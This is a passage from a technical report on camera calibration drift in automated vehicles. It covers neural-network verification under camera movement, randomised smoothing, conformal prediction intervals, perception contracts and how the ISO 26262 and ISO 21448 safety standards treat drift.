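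The vehicle can also correct its calibration and continue. Xia and colleagues rotate the lidar data by the estimated angle before the next frame. In their tests, most of the benefit came from training on misaligned data rather than from the correction. For vehicles 300 to 400 m away, misalignment reduced one detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, from 0.734 to 0.250. After training with misaligned data, the score under misalignment was 0.718 without the correction and 0.721 with it.

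Software that corrects calibration automatically may adjust the lidar's calibration even though the camera moved. Tahiraj and colleagues warn that it may also compensate for an intrinsic error by changing the extrinsics, which can leave some errors uncorrected. If the new estimate is less accurate than the old calibration, the correction makes the calibration worse. A yaw estimate that is off by 0.111 degrees, VirtualRect's average error on the second synthetic dataset, could introduce more error than the example drift.

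A cautious system would therefore change the calibration only when the estimated drift is clearly larger than the uncertainty of the estimate, and then check the result. On their poster, Moravec and Šára suggest that their monitor could validate corrections from their tracker. The two methods use the same sensors, so a check against vehicle motion would be more independent.

The software should also keep the original calibration and record how far the corrections have moved from it. A camera with a loose bracket may need increasingly large corrections, but the estimated distances will remain accurate until the camera turns too far or too quickly for the software to correct. If the vehicle requested a repair when the total correction passed a set limit, the driver could be warned while the safety functions still work, which did not happen in Tesla's recalled cars.

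## Proving a network's output stable under small camera movements

Every monitor has a detection limit. Aurora's alarm, for example, has a threshold of 0.1 degrees, so smaller camera turns don't trigger it. Tests can only sample these undetected turns, but a proof can cover every angle in a range. Researchers can now produce such proofs for small networks that classify small images. Driving networks are much larger and output distances instead of classes, which makes the proofs harder to obtain and affects how useful they are.

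### The property

Let x₀ be an image, κ a change in the camera's position or orientation, and B the range of changes to be covered. G(x₀, κ) is the image the camera would have taken after the change, and N is the network. A classifier is stable on x₀ if

class of N(G(x₀, κ)) = class of N(x₀), for every κ in B

A depth network needs a tolerance τ in metres instead of an exact match. The comparison also has to follow each point of the scene, because a turn moves everything in the image. If T(p) is the position to which the change moves pixel p, D₀ the original depth map and D the new one, the property is

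|D(T(p)) − D₀(p)| ≤ τ, for every κ in B

Without T, a comparison at the edge of a car could be between the distance to the car and the distance to the road behind it. On the example rig, B might contain every yaw angle from −0.1 to 0.1 degrees, and τ might be 2 m.

Each property concerns a single image, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the proof for many images and then judge, as with ordinary tests, whether those images represent the roads where the car will drive.

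### From camera movement to pixel values

A proof first needs a formula for the image after the movement. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive one for flat scenes. The team works at Joby Aviation, an aircraft maker, and Safe Intelligence, a company that verifies neural networks. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a road sign seen from two places. It has the form

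H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K₀⁻¹

K₀ and K are the intrinsic matrices before and after the movement, R and t are the camera's rotation and translation, and n and d are the surface's direction and distance. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so it holds for scenes of any shape. Calibration drift is mostly rotation. For example, a bracket that turns by 0.1 degrees about a point 5 cm from the lens moves the lens by less than 0.1 mm.

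For yaw, the pixel at (u, v), measured from the image centre, shows what was previously at

u₀ = f(f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

v₀ = fv / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

At the centre of the example rig's image, a yaw of 0.1 degrees gives u₀ = 1.75 pixels. This position falls between pixels, so the software interpolates between their brightness values.

The formula leaves out some effects of a real movement. Durand and colleagues assume the lens distortion is known and no object hides another as the camera moves. Where the turn brings new scenery into view, they fill the gap with black or copied pixels. They also assume that K equals K₀, so their proofs do not cover a change in focal length, although the general formula allows for one.

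### Bounding one pixel

The next step is to find limits on each pixel's brightness over the whole range of movement. Checking many angles is not enough, because the brightness could peak between two of them. The Lipschitz constant L closes this gap. It is the most that the brightness can change per unit of movement, so if the range runs from angle a to angle b, every brightness in between satisfies

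½[G(a) + G(b) − L(b − a)] ≤ G(ψ) ≤ ½[G(a) + G(b) + L(b − a)]

Suppose a pixel near the centre of the example rig's image has a brightness of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next two pixels in its row have 0.3 and 0.6. As the camera yaws from 0 to 0.1 degrees, the point the pixel shows moves 1.75 pixels along the row, and its brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.52. The largest brightness step between neighbours is 0.3, and one degree of yaw moves the image by 17.5 pixels, so L is about 5.2 per degree, and the brightness can change by at most 0.52 over 0.1 degrees. The formula then gives limits of 0.10 and 0.62, which are valid but looser than the true limits of 0.20 and 0.52.

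Splitting the range of angles in half tightens the limits. In the first half, from 0 to 0.05 degrees, the pixel only moves between neighbours that differ by 0.1, so L is a third as large and the limits are 0.20 and 0.29. In the second half, the limits are 0.27 and 0.54. The limits across both halves are therefore 0.20 and 0.54, and further splits would bring them closer to the true range.

Durand and colleagues go further and use limits on each pixel's brightness that slope with the camera angle. They fit straight lines to the brightness at a sample of angles, then use the Lipschitz constant to bound how far the true brightness could cross each line between samples. Moving each line by that amount makes it a valid limit. Sloping limits preserve how pixels change together. If two pixels brighten in step from 0.2 to 0.5 as the camera turns, their difference is always 0, but a fixed range for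 each pixel would allow any difference from −0.3 to 0.3.

### Carrying the bounds through the network

In bound propagation, a program called a verifier carries these limits through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron first multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. To find the highest possible sum, the verifier uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight.

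Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. If a sum can only be positive or only negative, the verifier can compute this step exactly. If it can range from, say, −0.2 to 0.6, the verifier has to enclose the bend at 0 between straight lines, which adds slack. The slack accumulates over the layers, and the final limits can be too wide to prove the output stable.

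When that happens, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and tries to prove the property for each one. It can divide the range of angles or treat a neuron's positive and negative cases separately. Each neuron it splits can double the number of cases, so a verifier can run out of time on a large network.

An attempt to prove stability can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A classifier passes if the lowest possible score of the right class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. A depth network passes if the limits on its predicted distance lie within the tolerance. A counterexample within the pixel limits may be an image that no camera movement could produce, so a failed proof does not show that a real camera movement would change the output.

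### Results for flat scenes and rotations

Durand and colleagues built on PWL, a 2024 method by Batten and colleagues for changes within the image plane, such as rotating a picture. They compared their version with PWL on in-plane rotations, the only ones both could handle. The main gain was in speed. For rotations of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, their version cut the time per image by 89%, from 910 to 99 seconds. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, it cut the time by 40%. The area between the upper and lower limits shrank by about 1% at 5 degrees and by up to 7% at 20 degrees.

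The method repeats its calculation for every pixel, and took 99 seconds for 1,024 pixels. At that rate, an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels would take about 27 hours on the same laptop. Verifying the network would then take additional time.

The team then tested networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. They used 100 images each from CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table shows the share of images for which they could prove that the class stays the same over the whole range of movement.

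| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll of up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch of up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw of up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Up to 1 m forward | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Up to 1 m sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Up to 1 m vertically | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Results were best for roll and sideways movement. Durand and colleagues note that, under their assumptions, these movements only rotate or slant the picture, as developers often do to training images. Pitch and yaw, the rotations that matter most for a drifting camera, change the perspective.

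The zeros for traffic signs are probably due more to the network than to the camera movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's weights and activations are restricted to 1 and −1 and that its accuracy on German signs is only 81.5%. The competition tested whether verifiers could prove this network and two similar ones stable against small changes in pixel values. Only one verifier solved any of the 45 cases, and it found 43 counterexamples and no proofs. In the camera-movement tests, the verifier ran out of time on 178 of the 600 combinations of traffic sign and movement, so some of the zeros are undecided cases.

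Stability is harder to prove over larger ranges. On MNIST, the share of images proven stable fell from 76% for yaw of up to 1 degree to 25% for 5 degrees and none for 10. These angles are hard to compare with those on a car because the test images have so few pixels. The images appear to span roughly 36 degrees, judging from the angles at which the method's formula breaks down. A yaw of 1 degree would then move a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image by less than a pixel, whereas a yaw of 0.1 degrees on the example rig moves the image by 1.75 pixels.

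In their last test, Durand and colleagues used a classifier they had trained to tell whether a runway is visible, so that a pilot can decide whether to continue an approach. The method suits runways because they are flat. Of the images the network classified correctly, they could prove stability for 16% under movements of up to 10 cm and for 1% under rotations of up to 1 degree. They had trained the network on images varied with random rotations, shifts and changes of perspective. Such training may make a network more stable in practice, but here it did not make stability provable for most of the images.

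### MetaRoom

VNN-COMP also has a benchmark for camera movement, MetaRoom, which Hanjiang Hu and four other researchers created for indoor robots. A network sorts images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes of object, and the verifier has to prove that the class does not change when the camera moves slightly along one axis or turns about another. Kaulen and colleagues give 0.00001 m and 0.00025 degrees as example ranges. The images come from a dense point cloud, a 3D model of measured points, so the scenes need not be flat.

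The 2025 competition had 100 MetaRoom cases. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, solved all of them, with 97 proofs and 3 counterexamples. The verifiers NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each found 94 proofs and 5 counterexamples. The least successful, nnenum, solved 51.

These high success rates apply to extremely small movements. A turn of 0.00025 degrees would shift the example rig's image by only 0.004 pixels, and the rig's drift of 0.1 degrees is 400 times as large. In principle, 400 proofs for adjacent ranges could cover a turn of up to 0.1 degrees either way. The competition allows at most six hours per benchmark, or 216 seconds per case, so 400 proofs could take up to a day for one image. Covering yaw, pitch and roll together in steps of this size would take 64 million proofs.

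Larger steps may be possible, since the benchmark does not test where the verifiers begin to fail. But the benchmark gives the verifiers a fixed range for each pixel instead of sloping limits, so they must allow for combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. The number of these combinations grows as the ranges widen.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same benchmark with the same image size and example ranges. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2025, won again in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck (a newcomer) and PyRAT. The best verifiers in both years combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

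### Errors in the proofs

A safety case that relies on a proof also relies on the software that produced it. In 2025, the organisers counted two of PyRAT's 97 MetaRoom proofs as wrong when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples. A counterexample this close to the limit can be valid on one computer and invalid on another because their rounding differs. In 2026, the organisers stopped using such borderline counterexamples to penalise a proof. That change settles the scoring, but a network in a car also runs on hardware with its own rounding.

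Other errors are larger. The 2025 competition included 50 cases with hidden counterexamples, so no correct proof was possible. The verifiers NeuralSAT and CORA still reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them, respectively, which Kaulen and colleagues consider a likely sign of bugs. Durand and colleagues list corrections made in April 2026 to code that had left out a term of the Lipschitz constant. If the constant is too small, the true pixel values can exceed the supposed limits.

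Running two independent verifiers would catch some of these mistakes. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

### Smoothing over random camera movements

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. The software generates many copies of the image, each as if the camera had moved by a random amount, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common class. If the movements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has a probability of at least p, the result cannot change for any movement smaller than

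r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The formula works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs.

The software has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose σ is 0.05 degrees and the network returns the same class for all of 1,000 random yaw angles. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.993 and the class is stable for turns of up to 0.12 degrees, which would cover the drift on the example rig.

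Guaranteeing the result for one image takes 1,000 runs of the network. At 10 images per second, a vehicle would need 10,000 runs per second, and as many as 36 guarantees per hour could be wrong. A manufacturer could instead calculate the guarantees in advance on test images, but they apply only to the smoothed classifier, so the vehicle would still have to run that classifier. Using only 100 runs per image reduces the camera turn covered by the guarantee to at most 0.075 degrees, even if every run gives the same result.

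The method also needs an image for each random movement. For rotations, software can warp the original image, although interpolation introduces small errors that the formula does not include. For changes of position, the software also needs the shape of the scene. The MetaRoom paper develops smoothing for camera motion, and Durand and colleagues note that this requires a point cloud of the scene.

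Smoothing can also give limits on a distance if the software returns the median of the network's estimates. For movements of up to one standard deviation (σ), the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the estimates at the original position. If a single-camera network relies only on where objects meet the ground, and σ is 0.1 degrees of pitch, these percentiles are about 47 m and 53 m for a car at 50 m. A fixed tilt of 0.1 degrees in each direction gives the same two distances, so the guarantee is valid but only confirms how sensitive the network is.

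### Proofs about distance

Durand and colleagues tested only classifiers, and none of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 competition covers a stereo network, a depth map or a BEV detector. The closest is cGAN, in which one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance when that distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings vary slightly. Three verifiers solved all 21 cases, proving 9 and finding counterexamples to 12.

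This benchmark shows that verifiers can handle a network that outputs a distance, at least for images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. However, the proofs apply to generated images, and the camera does not move. If the generator draws a car at the wrong size for the chosen distance, the proof can succeed even though the distance-estimating network is wrong about real cars.

Another benchmark uses a reduced version of the object detector YOLO on 52 × 52 pixel images. It requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object when pixel values change, but it does not limit how far the box may move. A proof that the network meets this requirement would therefore not rule out a confident error in position.

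### Stability and accuracy

A stability proof limits only how much a prediction can change, so limiting its error also requires measuring the error before the camera moves. If lidar shows that a network is wrong by 1 m on an image, and a proof limits the change to 2 m for turns of up to 0.1 degrees, the error after any such turn is at most 3 m. This works because turning a camera barely changes the true distance to an object. If the camera changes position, the calculation has to include the change in true distance.

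For a stereo network, stability can conflict with accuracy. After an inward yaw of 0.1 degrees on the example rig, a car at 50 m has the same disparity as a car at 61 m with correctly aligned cameras, so a network that relies on matching alone cannot distinguish the two. If such a network's disparity output were proven to hardly change under this yaw, it would also hardly change when a car really moved from 50 m to 61 m, and the network would be useless for measuring distance. A network that matches well should therefore fail this stability test, and only one that also uses cues such as apparent size could pass it and still be accurate.

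For a stereo matcher, it is better to prove that the disparity stays close to the correct value for the shifted images. This proof would rule out matching errors caused by misaligned rows. The effect of the yaw itself would have to be included later, when the software converts disparity to distance.

### Wrong numbers after the network

A proof about images also does not cover stored values that the software applies to the network's output. Suppose a servicing mistake changes the example rig's stored focal length from 1,000 pixels to 1,080. The cameras take the same images and the network returns the same disparity of 10 pixels, so any proof about the network still holds. But the software calculates a distance of 54 m instead of 50 m. In a BEV detector, stored values also enter in the middle of the network, so a proof would have to let them vary there too.

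The remedy is to include the conversion from disparity to distance in the property and give each stored value a range. Suppose the focal length and baseline of the example rig are each within 1% of their stored values, and the disparity of a car at 50 m is accurate to 0.2 pixels. From Z = fB/d, the calculated distance is between 48.0 and 52.1 m. A yaw of up to 0.1 degrees in either direction widens the range to between 41 and 63 m. A better verifier would not narrow it much, because nearly all of the extra width comes from the yaw. To guarantee a smaller error at 50 m, the manufacturer would have to limit the yaw with a stiffer mount or a more sensitive monitor.

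## Statistical coverage and perception contracts

Most certified bounds require analyzing the network's layers, which limits them to small networks. Conformal prediction uses only a network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. It uses the network's errors on earlier data to construct an interval around each new prediction, with a stated probability of containing the true value. A perception contract is instead based on the controller, and sets a limit on perception errors within which the vehicle remains provably safe.

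### Intervals from held-out errors

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers set aside some data that the network has not seen in training and calculate a score for each case, such as the absolute error in disparity. With n scores and a permitted miss rate α, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

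k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the interval for a new prediction μ runs from μ − q to μ + q. With 99 held-out cases and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest error.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, stresses that this guarantee requires no assumptions about the model. It holds even for a poor network, though the intervals will be wide.

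The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but neighbouring video frames do not, so engineers would do better to sample whole drives than individual frames.

The stated coverage is also an average over all frames. Suppose 80% of the frames are taken by day and 20% at night. If the intervals contain the true distance in every daytime frame but in only half of the night frames, their coverage is 90%.

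*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) applies the method to a car following another in a simulator. An ensemble of networks uses images from a left and a right camera to estimate the gap μ between the cars and a standard deviation σ. The score is the error divided by σ, so the interval is μ ± qσ and widens when the ensemble is uncertain. The controller also needs the difference in speed, which the software calculates from two successive gaps. Either gap's interval can miss the true value, so the guaranteed coverage for the gap and speed difference together falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

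Li and colleagues ensure exchangeability by fixing the simulator's configuration, including the directions in which the cameras point. Their guarantee applies only to that configuration, so it no longer covers a real car once a bent bracket changes where a camera points.

### Coverage after a camera turn

If the example rig's disparity errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, a 90% interval extends 1.645 pixels to each side of the prediction. For a car at 50 m, with a disparity of 10 pixels, a typical interval runs from 8.4 to 11.6 pixels, which corresponds to depths of 43 to 60 m.

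After an inward yaw of 0.1 degrees, the average measured disparity is 8.25 pixels. The typical interval now runs from 51 to 76 m and misses the car. It contains the true distance only when a random matching error happens to cancel enough of the bias:

Φ(1.645 − 1.75) − Φ(−1.645 − 1.75) ≈ 0.46

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Coverage has fallen from 90% to about 46%, although the interval's width in pixels has not changed.

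| Yaw between the cameras | Disparity bias | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 pixels | 90% |
| 0.02° | 0.35 pixels | 88% |
| 0.05° | 0.87 pixels | 77% |
| 0.1° | 1.75 pixels | 46% |
| 0.2° | 3.49 pixels | 3% |

A more precise network loses more coverage, because its intervals are narrower.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that coverage cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions. For the rig's absolute errors before and after the turn, this distance is 0.48, so coverage is at least 42%. But calculating this limit requires knowing the turn. According to the paper, estimating the distance from data is impractical, so it explores ways to estimate the loss of coverage from unlabelled data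 instead. Unlabelled road images may be little help, because they look ordinary after a turn of 0.1 degrees.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and is often much smaller than total variation. In one of the paper's examples, the new bound can guarantee 90% coverage where the total variation bound cannot at any setting. On the example rig, the two distances are equal, so the replacement does not help.

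### Sampling drift into the held-out data

The most direct repair is to include drift in the held-out data. Engineers can rotate the cameras by random amounts, physically or in software, and calculate the scores from the resulting errors. The intervals then have the stated coverage if drift on the road follows the distribution the engineers sampled.

Suppose the example rig's yaw is drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1 degrees. The 90% interval widens from 1.645 to 2.32 pixels on each side. For a car at 50 m, the wider interval runs from 41 to 65 m. Coverage averaged over all yaw angles returns to 90%, but it is 98% for a perfectly aligned rig and only 72% for one that has turned by the full 0.1 degrees. If a bent bracket turns a rig that far, the angle stays the same from frame to frame, so coverage would remain at 72% until someone repaired it.

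The interval would have to extend 3.03 pixels to each side to guarantee at least 90% coverage for every yaw in the range. For the car at 50 m, it would run from 38 to 72 m. The manufacturer would then not need to know how often each angle occurs, but would still have to show that no rig turns by more than 0.1 degrees.

### A robot policy with random camera offsets

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled camera drift for a simulated robot arm. The arm's policy, a network that converts images into movement commands, had to put a black bowl in a cabinet drawer and close the drawer. For each starting situation, the team drew one offset for a fixed camera. Roll, pitch and yaw each varied uniformly within ±1 degree, and position varied within ±1 mm along each axis.

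The team scored each starting situation by the largest difference between any movement command and the corresponding command from the correctly placed camera, across 16 stored moments. The score excluded the gripper's open-or-close command. From 200 starting situations, the team calculated a limit on this difference, which they call a radius, at 99% coverage.

The policy can also be trained to make the radius smaller. The method compresses the image features to 32 numbers, surrounds them with a box, and propagates the box through the rest of the policy, much as a verifier does. Training then penalises a wide range of resulting commands. Over three training runs, the median radius was 0.111 in the policy's command units, compared with 0.191 after ordinary training. On 100 new starting situations, the commands stayed within the radius in 99 to 100% of cases.

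The box is only a training aid. The guarantee comes from the sampled scores, because in some runs as few as 76% of the test cases stayed inside the box. For a new starting situation and camera offset, drawn the same way as before, the commands have at least a 99% chance of staying within the radius.

That probability covers starting situations and offsets together, so unlike a certified bound, it does not apply to each offset separately. Only one draw in 1,000 turns the camera by more than 0.9 degrees about all three axes. The 99% guarantee could still hold even if the policy exceeded the radius on every such draw. A robot whose camera had settled at one of those angles would then exceed the radius every time.

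The radius is also less certain than its 99% label suggests, because it is the second largest of 200 scores and so depends on a few extreme cases. A radius calculated this way has about a 9% chance of covering less than 98% of new cases.

The guarantee limits how far commands move from the original ones, which may be wrong. In a separate check of the trained policy, the arm completed its task in 86 to 98% of attempts. The study covers manipulation in a simulator, not driving. If the relative yaw of the example rig varied uniformly within ±1 degree, a 90% disparity interval would extend about 15.7 pixels to each side. A car at 50 m has a disparity of only 10 pixels, so its depth interval would start at about 19 m and have no upper limit.

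### Weighting the held-out data

Another repair gives more weight to the held-out cases that most resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by how much more common its input is in use than in the held-out data. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. When they sampled the test data so that some inputs became more common, coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell to 82.2%. With the correct weights, coverage rose to 90.8%.

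Weighting the held-out images could help when driving conditions change. If 10% of 1,000 held-out images were taken at night but a car does half its driving at night, each night image gets nine times the weight of a day image. This makes the interval less precise because, by the formula Tibshirani and colleagues use, the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to only about 360 unweighted ones.

The method assumes that a given input keeps the same distribution of true answers. Camera yaw breaks this assumption. Before the yaw, an image pair with a disparity of 8.25 pixels showed a car at about 61 m, and afterwards it shows one at 50 m. Reweighting the old images cannot correct for this, because they all pair that disparity with the old distance.

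Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, handle unknown changes by fixing the weights in advance, for example by making recent cases count more. If w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i as a share of the total, then for independent cases

loss of coverage ≤ Σ w̃ᵢ (2dᵢ − dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the error distribution of case i and that of the new case. The bound holds for any kind of change, but it is useful only if most of the weight is on cases similar to the new one.

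Suppose each measurement on the example rig has 1% less weight than the next, and the camera suddenly turns by 0.1 degrees. Immediately afterwards, the bound guarantees coverage of only about 18%. After 300 more measurements, those from before the turn have 5% of the weight, and the guarantee is back up to 86%. Each of the 300 new measurements needs a true distance, so the car must have another sensor to supply it.

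### Adapting the intervals online

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the intervals after every prediction. The software starts with the target miss rate α and updates a working value:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005 and narrows it.

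The average miss rate approaches the target no matter how the data change. After T predictions with these settings, it is within 181/T of 10%, so it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point after 18,100 predictions, or about half an hour at 10 per second. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adapts faster by also revising past predictions.

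Long-run average coverage can be good even when some intervals are useless. If the software keeps the original held-out errors, 90% coverage on the turned rig requires αₜ to fall to about 0.0024. One more miss would push αₜ below zero, and the method would then return several intervals of unlimited width before αₜ became positive again. These intervals always contain the true distance, so they raise average coverage without giving the controller any usable information.

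All of these online methods need feedback on whether each interval contained the true value. A stock forecaster gets this feedback the next day, but a car with only cameras may never get the true distance to a passing van. Lidar would provide that distance, but the car could then use the lidar to correct the disparity bias directly.

### What a perception contract proves

Conformal prediction says how often an interval contains the true distance, but not whether the vehicle is safe when one misses. A perception contract connects perception error to safety. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a set R of safe states in which the vehicle can always remain with a suitable control action. For each true state x, such as a position, speed and gap, the contract M lists the perception outputs that are acceptable. It must meet two conditions:

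Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x), for every x in R and every e in E

Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R, for every x in R and every y in M(x)

The perception system h produces an output from the state x and the environment e, and the contract covers the environments in E. The controller g turns an output y into a control action, and f gives the vehicle's next state. If both conditions hold and the vehicle starts in R, it is still in R after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step.

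Engineers can prove correctness from the equations of the vehicle and controller, but they usually test conformance on data because it depends on a learned network and on weather and light. Miao and colleagues cite earlier perception contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight.

Suppose the vehicle that needs 43 m to stop from 20 m/s uses the example rig and brakes once a stationary obstacle appears to be 50 m away or closer. A simple contract is that an obstacle at 43 m never appears farther away than 50 m. If the contract holds, the vehicle stops in time. The true disparity at 43 m is 11.6 pixels and the disparity for 50 m is 10 pixels, so the errors that make an obstacle look farther away can total at most 1.6 pixels.

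An inward yaw of 0.1 degrees causes an error of 1.75 pixels and breaks this contract by itself. If matching errors can reach 0.5 pixels, the contract allows the cameras to turn by no more than about 0.065 degrees.

### Correcting perception in 54 simulated scenarios

The vehicle cannot check a contract directly while driving, because it does not know its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore work out which states could have produced the current output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of those states were the true one. On the example rig, if the measured distance is 50 m and errors can reach 1.6 pixels, the true distance could be anywhere from 43 to 60 m, and the controller would act as if it were 43 m.

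The team tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. One network detected the other car and another detected the lane. The system converted the detections to positions using a depth camera and the known camera intrinsics and extrinsics. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers.

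The car was safe in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception, but in only nine with the learned perception alone, all of them in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe, and those 33 runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

In the logs of the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was at times outside the software's set of possible states. This violated the contract's conformance condition, so the proof no longer applied. The team had learned these sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, recorded during three hours of simulated driving. On test data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

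The proof requires conformance at every step, and at a rate of 91.2%, conformance would rarely last a whole drive. It probably also failed at times in some of the 33 recovered runs without causing an accident, although Miao and colleagues do not report this. The recoveries are therefore good evidence that acting on the riskiest state helps, but weaker evidence that the proof applied.

Failures also depended on the steering controller. Nine of the 12 occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third. The controller affects which positions and angles the car reaches, and therefore which perception errors occur. A manufacturer that changes only the steering software may have to test conformance again.

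The scenarios varied the weather but kept the camera calibration correct. Engineers could add camera angle to the environments in E and collect data with rotated cameras. The sets of possible states would then grow, and the car would drive more cautiously.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the vehicle and its perception with ranges of probabilities instead of a fixed error limit, so the method suits networks that cannot meet a contract every time. It verifies the model's safety, then validates the model in the environment where the vehicle will operate. However, if a camera turns after validation, the error probabilities may no longer lie within the ranges.

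### Checking the conditions while driving

Each of these guarantees about the network holds only if the cameras or the data meet a certain condition. That condition has to be checked on the road, using something other than the network's own output.

| Guarantee | Condition | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal interval | The cameras point as they did for the held-out data | A monitor sensitive to small turns |
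| Interval with sampled drift | Drift in the fleet follows the sampled distribution | Drift measurements from many cars |
| Weights for more common inputs | The same images still correspond to the same distances | A monitor sensitive to small turns |
| Weights for recent cases, or online adaptation | True distances are available after a turn | Lidar or radar |
| Perception contract | Every output stays within the permitted error | A monitor that reacts before drift uses up the permitted error |

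Engineers can at least use the contract to determine how sensitive the monitor must be. VirtualRect's average yaw error was well below the 0.065-degree limit on one synthetic dataset but above it on the other.

The monitor's misses also limit the guarantee. At the rates assumed in the false-alarm example, the cameras would violate the contract without triggering an alarm in 1 in 20,000 drives, and a better proof of the controller would not change that number.

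## What safety standards and vehicle rules require

If a monitor misses some calibration drift, the manufacturer has to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable and defend that decision to others. Safety standards describe how to argue that the risk is acceptable. Most are voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to them. Vehicle regulations are binding, and several important ones were changing in late 2026.

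### Faults and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. ISO 21448, often called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. Possenti and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers, so a manufacturer has to assign each hazard to one standard or the other.

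Calibration drift is hard to assign to either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If one camera of the example rig turns by 0.1 degrees, the camera, the processor and the network can all still meet their specifications. The part that moved is a bracket, which is not electronic, but the software now holds the wrong value for the camera's angle, which looks like a fault. Possenti and colleagues place calibration faults mainly under ISO 26262, although they say that miscalibration due to ageing may fall under either standard. Their list also puts a single cause in two categories. It classes a loosened mount as an environmental fault, which they assign to ISO 21448, while it classes a shift between sensors caused by vibration as a calibration fault.

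As a result, both analyses can leave drift out. The engineers responsible for the ISO 26262 analysis may find no electronic failure that turns a camera, and so leave misalignment to the team that tests performance. That team may consider a turned camera a fault and test only freshly calibrated ones, so both teams can finish their work without setting a limit on drift.

A analysis of camera failures can overlook misalignment. In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci examined a vehicle's front camera using failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method of listing how each component can fail and what happens next. They list 26 failures, from dead pixels to ice, but not a misaligned mounting. Their analysis covers the lens, camera body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, but not the bracket. Their summary also includes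 only two effects, an altered image or no image, whereas a turned camera takes a normal picture of a slightly different view.

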